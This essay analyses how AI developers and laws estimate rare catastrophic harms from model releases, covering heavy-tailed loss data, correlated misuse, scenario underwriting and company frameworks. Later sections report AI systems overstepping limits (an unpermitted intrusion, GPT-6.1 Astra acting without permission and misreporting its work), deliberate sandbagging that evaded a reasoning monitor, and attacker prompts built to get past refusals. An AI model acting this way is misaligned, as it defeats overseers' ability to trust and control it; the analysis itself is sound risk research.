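*On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (2007) finds that small and large terrorist attacks since 1968 follow the same power law. It disputes the view of many analysts that the deadliest attacks are outliers with little connection to ordinary ones.

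Estimates of the tail index vary. *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) uses data on fatal attacks from 1968 to 2008 and finds an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.2 for attacks with at least ten deaths. That exponent describes how common attacks of exactly a given size are, and the tail index is one less, or about 1.4. *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, an earlier study of attacks up to 2004, found an exponent close to 2, which means a tail index close to 1. Expected harm is finite if the index is 1.4 and infinite if it is 1, so the choice of data and method can determine which result the analyst gets. Semivariance is infinite at both values unless the analyst caps the possible harm.

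Ordinary terrorist attacks are also a poor guide to severe ones. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) reports that a power law fitted to all 13,274 fatal attacks predicts that 4.0% will kill at least ten people, whereas 7.5% did. A fit to the severe attacks alone avoids this error but leaves only 994 events from 40 years.

With so few events, the margin of error of 0.2 around the tail index of 1.4 matters a great deal. The 994 attacks amount to about 25 a year. If the power law held far beyond the deadliest attack on record, the yearly chance of an attack killing at least 100,000 people would be about 1 in 2,500 with an index of 1.2 and about 1 in 100,000 with an index of 1.6.

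Losses from cyber incidents seem to have an even heavier tail. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found tail indices generally below 1 across business sectors and incident types. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites two other studies with estimates between 0.6 and 0.7. If these estimates are right, the average of past losses is an unreliable guide, because one record loss can change it substantially. The figure of $500 billion a year used in the earlier estimates of expected cyber harm may have the same weakness.

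An estimate below 1 doesn't prove that the average is infinite. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) points out that nobody can be certain that a real set of losses comes from a distribution with an infinite average. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* describes a study of bank losses from fraud, errors and failed systems, in which six of eight business lines had an index below 1, but only two were below it by a statistically significant margin.

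Readers comparing these studies also need to check which number each one reports. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), for example, reports the inverse of a, so a higher number there means a heavier tail.

The evidence on epidemics is disputed. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths in 72 epidemics since 429 BC and found an extremely heavy tail, with an index below 1. They used a technique they had first developed for war deaths to turn this into a large but finite risk. In *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), Taleb concludes that nobody should manage such risks using the expected average or any single estimate.

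In *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, Corral (2020) reanalysed the same 72 epidemics. He found that a power law may fit, but that distributions without such a heavy tail, such as a truncated log-normal, could explain the data equally well. Both kinds of distribution give similar probabilities within the range of the data, but their estimates differ beyond it, most of all for the epidemics that matter most to a developer.

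None of these records measures how much risk a release would add. The epidemics were overwhelmingly natural, the cyber figures mostly count the affected organisations' own losses, and nearly all the attackers worked without capable AI. AI could make attacks more frequent, or it could change the index. If the index fell from 1.5 to 1.4, the share of billion-dollar attacks that exceed $1 trillion would double, but the share that exceed $2 billion would rise by only 7%, so a developer that watched only the smaller attacks would hardly notice the change.

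Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, gives a theoretical reason to expect heavy-tailed losses from AI. In his model, an AI system is stable until some quantity, such as computing power, crosses a threshold. The system's state then jumps, and losses follow something like a power law. The model uses no data, and two of its assumptions conflict, because one requires the distance past the threshold to shrink towards zero as losses grow and the other requires it to increase. For now, the model is at most a suggestion of how heavy tails might arise.

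### Attackers who adapt

Unlike earthquakes, attackers look for valuable and poorly defended targets, and they change their methods when a developer blocks the old ones. A filter that stops 99% of last year's attacks may stop a much smaller share of next year's, because attackers will have had time to learn how to get past it.

The probability and severity of misuse therefore tend to rise together. More people want to use an ability that could do more damage, and a capable group is more likely both to succeed and to choose a target where success does great harm. Errors in the two estimates may occur together for the same reason, so the last column of the first table describes a realistic case.

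This is a problem for any method that multiplies averages, as the cyber risk models do. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, two researchers at the Federal Reserve writing in a personal capacity, illustrate it with a simulated AI agent that deals with a financial company's customers. The average loss per session looks like the product of three averages:

chance of a harmful action × severity of the harm × reach of the action.

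The agent can take up to 12 consequential actions in a session. An attacker manipulates it in 3% of sessions. In those sessions, the chance that each action causes a financial loss rises from 0.4% to 18%. The share of the damage that the company can undo falls from 85% to 25%, because a capable attacker hides the evidence. Each harmful action also reaches two and a half times as far.

Multiplying the averages gives an expected loss of $838 per session. The true average in the simulation is more than twice that, $1,775, because all three factors are at their worst in the same sessions. The error is far greater in the tail, where one session in a thousand loses at least $373,084, or 210 times the true average. Attackers manipulated the agent in 3% of all sessions but in 98% of the worst 1%.

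Nagaraj and Lee chose these parameters for illustration, so the factor of 210 is not an estimate for any real system. But the direction of the error doesn't depend on the exact parameters, as long as the factors rise together.

Multiplying the average chance of success by the average damage can underestimate expected harm, and the error is larger for semivariance, which squares the damage. Suppose that in nine years out of ten only amateurs try to misuse a model, with a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of harm. In the tenth year a skilled group tries, with a 50% chance of doing $100 billion. On average, the chance of success is 5.9% and the damage from a success is $10.9 billion. Multiplying these averages gives an expected harm of about $0.64 billion, but the true figure is about $5 billion, nearly eight times as high. The same averages give a semivariance of about 7, but the true figure is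 about 500, roughly 71 times as high.

A developer can avoid this by estimating harm separately for each kind of attacker and then averaging the results. It still needs to anticipate how each kind will respond to its safeguards. Nagaraj and Lee suggest looking for the worst value of

expected harm − cost to the attacker

over a set of possible attacks. Financial analysts use a similar formula, but what they subtract reflects how implausible a scenario is. Nagaraj and Lee replace implausibility with the attacker's cost, since attackers choose what to do and will favour attacks that do a lot of harm for little effort.

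The simulation started from safeguards that met every limit and then made the attacks worse in several ways. Moderately increasing every factor at once broke all the limits, with harm at 1.5 to 2.3 times the permitted level. Some larger changes to a single factor broke only one or two limits. A developer that tests its safeguards against one change at a time could therefore miss the most worrying case.

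Attacks also cluster, since one trick can defeat many copies of a model. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 256 agents that shared one underlying model and found that the amount needed per agent to cover tail losses was about five times as high as for 256 independent agents. The first successful attack may also make a second more likely.

### Scenarios and underwriters

If past events are a poor guide, a developer can ask experts to imagine future ones. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which one group writes the scenarios and a different group quantifies them.

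They take their model from an exercise in American terrorism insurance, in which the government gives insurers a detailed description of an attack that has never happened and asks how much it would cost them. In one example, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The description specifies the street corner, the amount of explosive and the wind direction, and the insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and compensation for injured workers.

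Carpenter and colleagues would repeat the exercise for AI and add estimates of probability. Under their proposal, an agency writes a scenario, experienced underwriters estimate its yearly chance and its cost, and the agency publishes the scenario with a revised estimate of the total risk before writing the next one. Disasters can be divided into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not seen, and those that nobody has imagined. Each round moves one disaster from the third class to the second.

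The benefit is easiest to see in expected harm. Suppose a catastrophe like model B's could happen in 20 ways, each with a 0.01% yearly chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. Their total expected harm is $2 billion a year. An analyst who thought of only five of them would report $0.5 billion, even with perfect estimates for those five.

Keeping the writers and underwriters apart should also help reduce exaggeration. People who have spent weeks inventing a catastrophe may come to find it likely, while underwriters who had no part in the story can give it a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that this works only if the underwriters stay calm. If they are as anxious as the writers, the process can produce a false alarm that a less imaginative analyst would have avoided. Their claim that even biased speculation is better than none therefore seems true only if the new estimates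 are not badly inflated.

The method suits expected harm better than semivariance. Carpenter and colleagues assume that the underwriters' errors in estimating severity average to zero, which leaves the expected loss unbiased. Semivariance squares the harm, so the same errors bias it upward. If B's true harm is $1 trillion and the underwriters are equally likely to estimate $0.5 trillion or $1.5 trillion, their average estimate is right, but their average squared harm is 25% too high.

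Heavy tails cause a further problem because the mathematics of *Dark Speculation* assumes a finite average loss and a stronger condition that no power law meets unless the analyst caps the losses. If cyber losses have a tail index below 1, the underwriters would have to agree on a cap before their estimates had a meaningful average.

Carpenter and colleagues list other limits. Their model treats catastrophes as independent, although a new method of attack might cause several in a row. Scenario writers may favour scenarios that resemble past events or that they understand, and malicious people may learn from what the agency publishes. That last problem seems most serious for biological misuse, where a scenario detailed enough to produce an estimate could also help an attacker. A developer could keep such scenarios private, but fewer people could then check the estimates.

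### Belief, plausibility and ranges

Underwriters still have to give one probability for each scenario, and a single number doesn't show how much of it is based on evidence. An issue brief from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends two other numbers, called Belief and Plausibility.

CSET gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. The Belief in a star is 1/6, because you know of one star among the six sides. The Plausibility is 4/6, because only two sides definitely have no star. The gap between them comes from ignorance, and it closes once you have seen all six sides. You might instead estimate the probability as 1/3 from the three sides you have seen, but that estimate doesn't account for the three you haven't.

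CSET suggests that policymakers who ask for the probability of an AI risk should also ask how strong the evidence is that it will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Suppose the answers give model B's catastrophe a Belief of 0.001% and a Plausibility of 0.3%. Expected harm then lies between $10 million and $3 billion, CVaR at 99% between $1 billion and $300 billion, and semivariance between 10 and 3,000.

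The developer still has to decide how to act on the range. Using the Plausibility is cautious, but when there is no evidence either way, Belief is zero and Plausibility is 100%. A developer that always used the Plausibility would therefore treat as certain any catastrophe it had no evidence for or against, which is close to the worst-case rule.

A range can still be enough to compare two models, and the measure with the wider range can give the more dependable ranking. Suppose the chance of B's catastrophe could be anywhere from 0.001% to 0.1%, and its size anywhere from $100 billion to $10 trillion. B's expected harm is then between $1 million and $10 billion. Model A's is $100 million, so either model could be worse by that measure. B's semivariance has an even wider range, from 0.1 to 100,000, but A's is 0.1, so B is at least as bad as A throughout that range.

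That ranking relies on knowing model A's figures well, which is plausible for ordinary misuse because there are many cases to count. The ranking doesn't show whether model B is acceptable, because with a limit of 1 on the semivariance, B might pass easily or fail by a factor of 100,000.

The shape of the severity distribution is also uncertain, so one approach is to fit many curves instead of one. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* fits 100 power laws to random samples of the recorded attacks. The spread of the curves shows how much the estimate depends on which attacks happened to occur. It doesn't show the error from assuming that severity follows a power law or that future attackers will resemble past ones.

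Another approach is to consider every distribution within a set distance of the original estimate and use the worst result. If the distance is relative entropy, this has the same limitation as the coherent measures, since it can't add new outcomes. The Wasserstein distance also allows harms to move to sizes that nobody has observed, though larger moves use up more of the set distance. Nagaraj and Lee recommend it for attacks that don't exist yet. The developer still has to choose the distance, and a larger one never makes the model look less dangerous.

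### Whether to use such probabilities at all

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that numbers like these should guide public policy. They think forecasters of human extinction from AI have no past cases to count, unlike car insurers, and no reliable theory, unlike astronomers predicting asteroid impacts. Forecasters therefore rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

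A good track record wouldn't show which forecasters to trust on rare risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One always reports it. The other reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower, so she overstates all of those risks, some of them enormously. On a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that she is the worse forecaster, and on another it would take about a trillion. She would put model B's chance of catastrophe at 1% instead of 0.01%. Although her record would look excellent, her estimates of the model's expected harm and semivariance would both be 100 times too high.

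Underestimates are easier to catch, but only after a disaster. A forecaster who had given the event zero probability would then receive an infinite penalty under the first rule. Narayanan and Kapoor think this encourages unsure forecasters to report the high end of their range.

Severe misuse is easier to estimate than extinction because people have committed cybercrime and terrorism before, and researchers can test how much a model helps with particular steps of an attack. The objection is therefore weaker for ordinary ransomware than for a pandemic, where records are thin and the probability of the most extreme outcomes is disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't object in principle to giving unique events a probability, and they accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions.

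Most of the people who would bear the harm from a release have no say in it. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict AI, because they think governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of guesses. For a release, the same concern for the people affected could put the burden on the developer. If an unsupported estimate of a 1% risk is not enough to justify a restriction, it is hard to see why an unsupported estimate of 0.01% should be enough to justify a release.

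Readers of the essay raised two further objections. One is that a probability of disaster is not useful for policy without an estimate of how much a policy would change it, and that AI has no clear baseline because companies already make their systems safer to sell them. This is a difficulty for forecasts about AI in general, but a smaller one for a release decision, where the baseline is the world in which the developer withholds the model.

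The other objection is that uncertainty is a reason to prepare for high risk as well as low risk. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that fit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that the policies should also do some good if the risk is high. Giving cyber defenders early access to model B could meet both conditions. It helps them repair weaknesses whatever the true risk is, and the developer can withdraw access if the higher estimates start to look right. Publishing the weights would do well only if the low estimates were correct, because the developer couldn't take the weights back.

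## What developers and laws use today

Developers mostly avoid estimating rare harms by setting capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold the model. Testers can find out within days whether a model can break into a well-protected web browser, but nobody can tell whether releasing it adds a 0.01% or a 0.1% chance per year of a $1 trillion loss.

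A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, not on the risk of releasing it. A model has the same abilities whether the developer gives it to ten companies or publishes its weights, but the likelihood and size of the possible harms are very different. When a model crosses a threshold, the developer still has to estimate how likely and how large the remaining harm is to decide whether its safeguards are good enough for the planned release. Published frameworks usually express this judgment only with a word such as "sufficiently" or "adequate".

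### Company frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) classes a model as "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open new ones. A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

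The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If that phrase specified a maximum probability, it would be a limit on P(L > t), with t at several hundred billion dollars. Model A would always meet the limit because its harm cannot exceed $1 billion, but whether model B met it would depend on the maximum chosen.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts an ability as risk-relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Requiring a danger to be measurable is practical, since a threshold is useless if no test can show that a model has crossed it. But this means an ability that could do enormous harm gets no threshold if nobody yet knows how to test for it. OpenAI keeps a separate list of research categories for such areas.

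In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported. The rewrite came after OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI model host Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes some of the changes. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to the public. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases. These changes focus on a particular model in a particular setting, which is closer to estimating L than a capability level is, though what counts as "sufficient" is still a matter of judgement.

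Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists catastrophic outcomes, then the scenarios that could lead to them, then the abilities each scenario requires. A model crosses the threshold if it would "substantially contribute" to one of the scenarios. Meta rates the model before safeguards, assesses the remaining risk after them, and leaves the decision to its Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk. Meta considers severity when choosing which outcomes to list, but then applies the same test to a scenario with a million deaths as to one with a billion. The first version, from 2025, used a weaker test, which was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario. Under that test, a model that gave attackers no more help than a rival's model already did would not have crossed the threshold.

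*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, examines earlier versions of five frameworks, including Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's. The essay is part of a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but the views are their own. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version sets each critical capability level at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable paths. If a model reaches a level, a corporate body must find its safety case adequate before general release. Anthropic's March 2025 version required stricter safeguards once a model crossed thresholds for weapons or autonomous AI research, and a pause in development if the company could not put those safeguards in place. Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

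### Statutory thresholds

The laws give figures for severity but not for probability. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after she and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

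| Text | People harmed | Money lost | Wording on probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Risk "sufficiently" minimised |
| SB 53 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | "Foreseeable and material" risk |
| RAISE Act (June 2025 text) | 100 or more | At least $1 billion | "Unreasonable" risk |
| EU code of practice | No figure | No figure | Criteria set by the developer |

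The Californian definition covers much less than L. Model A's $1 billion would come from many ordinary break-ins, none of which would reach the threshold alone. The definition also covers only certain routes to harm. It includes expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it includes a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. If model B's catastrophe were an attack on power grids in which hackers directed the model at every step, even a $1 trillion loss might fall outside the definition, although the same loss from a pathogen would fall inside it.

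SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess capability thresholds, but it doesn't set a level of risk above which they can't release a model. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices meet this law and the European code, and described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of those practices.

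The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) comes closest to requiring a decision rule. Developers who sign it must state in advance which risks they will accept, leave a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risks meet their criteria. They normally define tiers of risk by a model's capabilities, and may add estimates of the risk itself. Under the code, they also estimate probability and severity, using anything from a word such as "moderate" to a full probability distribution. A developer could therefore comply with the code by setting a limit on expected harm, CVaR or semivariance, or without using any of these measures.

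### Limited access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners instead of the public. The simulated network attack and Mozilla's work on Firefox, both described earlier, showed the model's abilities but not the number of likely attackers or the size of the losses, so deciding to restrict the release required judgement. Anterola and colleagues, not Anthropic, estimated the harm from public access in dollars.

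The decision also doesn't show which risk measure, if any, Anthropic had in mind, because expected harm, semivariance and CVaR can all fall when fewer attackers have access to a model.

### Restricted functions in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI restricted what most users could do with GPT-6 Astra, but not who could use it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not yet meet stricter security controls. It based this decision on the upper end of a range, which is similar to using CSET's Plausibility instead of its Belief.

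A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded on 1 September that the model qualified.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts gave Astra a web browser's source code and standard research tools, and supervised it without offering ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that lacked some protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours. It also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, though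 OpenAI suspects that the model remembered some of the flaws from its training.

The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. The threshold alone did not settle whether a browser and an operating system in OpenAI's own tests counted as "many" well-protected systems, so someone had to decide. A precautionary reading was reasonable, given the harm that could result from underestimating Astra.

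OpenAI also tested its safeguards with prompts that attacker models had written to get around refusals in cybersecurity. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rate doesn't give the probability of harm, partly because attackers can try more than once. If each prompt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried ten would have a 59% chance of getting through at least once. However, OpenAI chose difficult prompts and tested the model without the additional filters it uses in its public service. Four outside companies that attacked the whole system found no bypass that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

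To judge whether the safeguards were sufficient, OpenAI considered three kinds of catastrophe: a self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system "with multibillion-dollar consequences". That phrase is the closest the card's account of cyber risk comes to a severity figure, and the account gives no probability for any of the three. *Path to Astra* gives neither a severity figure nor a probability. The card summarises an internal report that OpenAI keeps private, partly because the report could help attackers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation based on that report, and the company's leaders decided that the safeguards were sufficient.

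Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a demonstration attack for a known flaw. With Daybreak Blue, a setting for approved defenders, it completed 92%. The public and approved users therefore have access to very different capabilities, and each group needs its own estimate of L. Averaging the two estimates would hide the risk that someone steals an approved user's account, which OpenAI includes among the threats it considers.

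### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised task and in telling users what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). OpenAI did not give a capability threshold as its reason.

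Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. The model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against the danger of unauthorised actions. Neither Rai nor Mint gives a failure rate or the numerical threshold the model missed. The decision shows that OpenAI will hold back a model over its behaviour, but not how much bad behaviour it would accept or whether it gives one destructive action more weight than many trivial ones.

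OpenAI has published figures of this kind for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model. According to an appendix to the Astra system card, OpenAI simulated the model on 50,319 internal coding tasks and graded any misbehaviour by severity. The model received 42 flags at level 3 or above, or 0.083% of tasks, and none at level 4. The event and its severity are both specific enough to set a limit on the probability of harm.

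Even so, the test provides little evidence about the rarest failures. It produced no level 4 flags in 50,319 tasks, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1 in 17,000. At that rate, a billion customer tasks a year would produce about 60,000 such events. OpenAI also cautions that internal work differs from what customers do with the model.

### Risk limits behind capability thresholds

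Koessler and colleagues proposed a compromise between limits on risk and limits on capability. A developer would first set a risk limit, for example that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of cybercrime damage by more than a given number of percentage points. The developer would then use a risk model to work out which capabilities would push risk past that limit, and set its capability thresholds there. Day-to-day decisions would rely mainly on these thresholds, which are easier to test.

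They argue that a risk limit set in advance makes it harder for a developer to rationalize accepting whatever risk its new model has. It also lets a company compare spending on biological safeguards with spending on cybersecurity. But the estimates are unreliable, and a limit on estimated risk rewards whoever produces a low estimate. They therefore want risk limits to inform both the capability thresholds and the release decision, but not to determine either.

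The choice of risk measure still matters under this arrangement because it determines where the capability threshold goes. Suppose a regulator considers model A only just acceptable and sets the limit for each measure at A's score. Suppose also that a group attempts a $1 trillion attack once every 100 years on average, and can succeed only with the model's help. If s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, the yearly chance of catastrophe is s/100. For model B, s is 1%.

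| Measure | Limit (model A's score) | Highest acceptable s |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of more than $0.5 billion | 10% | Any |
| Expected harm | $0.1 billion | 1% |
| CVaR at 99% | $1 billion | 0.1% |
| Target semivariance (t = 0) | 0.1 | 0.001% |

The capability threshold would be the test result at which experts expect s to reach the figure in the last column. With expected harm as the measure, the chance of success at which the developer had to act would be 1,000 times as high as with semivariance. With the probability of harm above $0.5 billion as the measure, no level of capability would require the developer to act, because even attacks that always succeeded would cause a catastrophe in only 1% of years.

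In 2025 and 2026, researchers started to build the risk models this proposal needs. Murray and colleagues built nine models of cyberattacks, and Anterola and colleagues used expected harm to compare different companies' thresholds. The link between test scores and s is still the weakest part. A few dozen test attempts are too few to distinguish a success rate of 0.1% from one of 0.001%. A developer that adopted semivariance would therefore have to set its capability threshold well below the point where it expected danger and accept some false alarms.

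OpenAI's biology thresholds show how much judgement this step already takes. The company set provisional thresholds for three new tests of whether Astra could help an expert create a novel threat. It did so after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and said the thresholds were difficult to set. Astra did not cross any of the three. On one test it scored 0.42 against a threshold of 0.75, but there is no agreed way to convert that result into a probability of an epidemic.

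### The argument over missing numbers

Collman and colleagues object that none of the frameworks they examined states how much risk may remain after safeguards or describes how to estimate it. They want developers to estimate their chance of failing to anticipate, detect, or contain a dangerous ability. Suppose tests have a 5% chance of missing an ability that, without safeguards, would carry a 1% yearly chance of catastrophe. This adds a 0.05% yearly chance of catastrophe, five times model B's risk, even if every safeguard for detected abilities works perfectly.

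A low score on a test for a dangerous ability is weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks that ability. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of hazardous knowledge and hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, whereas it had caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra did this on instruction, so the result doesn't show that it hides its abilities of its own accord.

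Some of the criticism is out of date. Collman and colleagues judged OpenAI's December 2023 framework, which the company has since replaced, and Meta has revised its own. But the post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly complains that the 2025 version's sections on safeguards mostly don't specify how confident the company must be that the safeguards work.

Developers have given some reasons to be cautious about numbers. In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star", as quoted in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The company said it is hard to make them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. Meta says evaluating AI models is a nascent science, and it leaves some possible catastrophes out of its thresholds until it can measure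 them rigorously.

These are good reasons to distrust a single figure such as 0.01%, but much weaker reasons to publish no estimate at all. A company that declares a risk sufficiently low has already placed it below some limit, and leaving out the number only makes that judgement harder to check. The company could instead publish a range and its most important assumptions. Collman and colleagues give the example of dangerously persuasive AI, which Anthropic left out of its 2025 commitments because it did not understand the ability well enough. Poor understanding did not justify the omission, though an estimate that the risk was below some percentage could have.

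They also suspect that developers avoid numbers because an honest total would alarm investors and governments. If they are right, requiring numbers would give the same companies a reason to report low ones. Someone who doesn't profit from the release therefore needs to make the estimate, or at least review it.

### Risk relative to competitors

OpenAI's framework lets it relax its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Before relaxing them, OpenAI must confirm that the risk has really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that relaxing them doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

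A sound argument for such clauses is that a release adds less harm if attackers can already use an equally capable model. In that case, a careful developer that withheld its model would give up the model's benefits and prevent little harm.

The argument can undercount harm when developers apply it to releases that haven't happened yet. Suppose two companies each have a model like B. Releasing either one alone would add $100 million of expected harm a year, and releasing both would add $120 million. If each company assumes that the other will release, each correctly counts only $20 million as its own contribution. Both then release, which makes both assumptions true, but $80 million of the harm appears in neither company's estimate.

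A developer can limit this distortion by counting only models that are already available and can't easily be withdrawn, such as those whose weights a competitor has published. The developer still needs to keep a running total across relaxations, because each one could easily meet the condition about overall risk even if all of them together might not.

*Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (InfoCom, 1 December 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's leaders for industry-wide capability limits. Each company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before a model exceeded a limit. Companies that took more precautions would then no longer lose ground to those that took fewer. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

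The suggested measure is perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. Perplexity is even further from L than a hacking test is, because it doesn't measure attackers, access or damage. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A common limit on perplexity could remove the incentive to match a competitor's weaker safeguards, but someone would still have to work out how that limit relates to harm.

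### Losses that stop at the developer

A developer can also distort the measure by counting only what it stands to lose itself. Suppose its losses can't exceed $10 billion, because that is all the company is worth. If it has to pay for the harm it causes up to that amount, its expected costs are

A: 10% × $1 billion = $100 million

B: 0.01% × $10 billion = $1 million.

Models A and B have the same expected harm to society, but A costs the developer 100 times as much. If both earned the same revenue, the developer would prefer to release B.

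Changing the risk measure doesn't solve this. With the developer's capped loss in place of L, target semivariance at t = 0 is 0.1 for A and 0.01 for B, and CVaR at 99% is $1 billion for A and $0.1 billion for B. B now appears ten times safer than A on measures that would normally penalise it, because the cap excludes 99% of B's catastrophic loss.

The cap also weakens the developer's financial reason to adopt the safeguards that matter most. Cutting the chance of B's catastrophe by 90% would prevent $90 million of expected harm a year but save the developer only $0.9 million. Halving the catastrophe from $1 trillion to $500 billion would save the developer nothing, since either loss would bankrupt it. In practice the cap may be even lower, because victims would have to prove that the model contributed to their losses.

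The fines in the new laws are too small to close the gap. SB 53 allows fines of at most $1 million per violation of its rules on publishing, reporting and following a framework, and causing a catastrophe is not itself a violation. Compulsory insurance could raise the amount a developer can pay, but probably not to $1 trillion. For harms above that amount, a regulator has to require the safeguards directly, or require the developer to base its decision on L and let someone else check the estimate.
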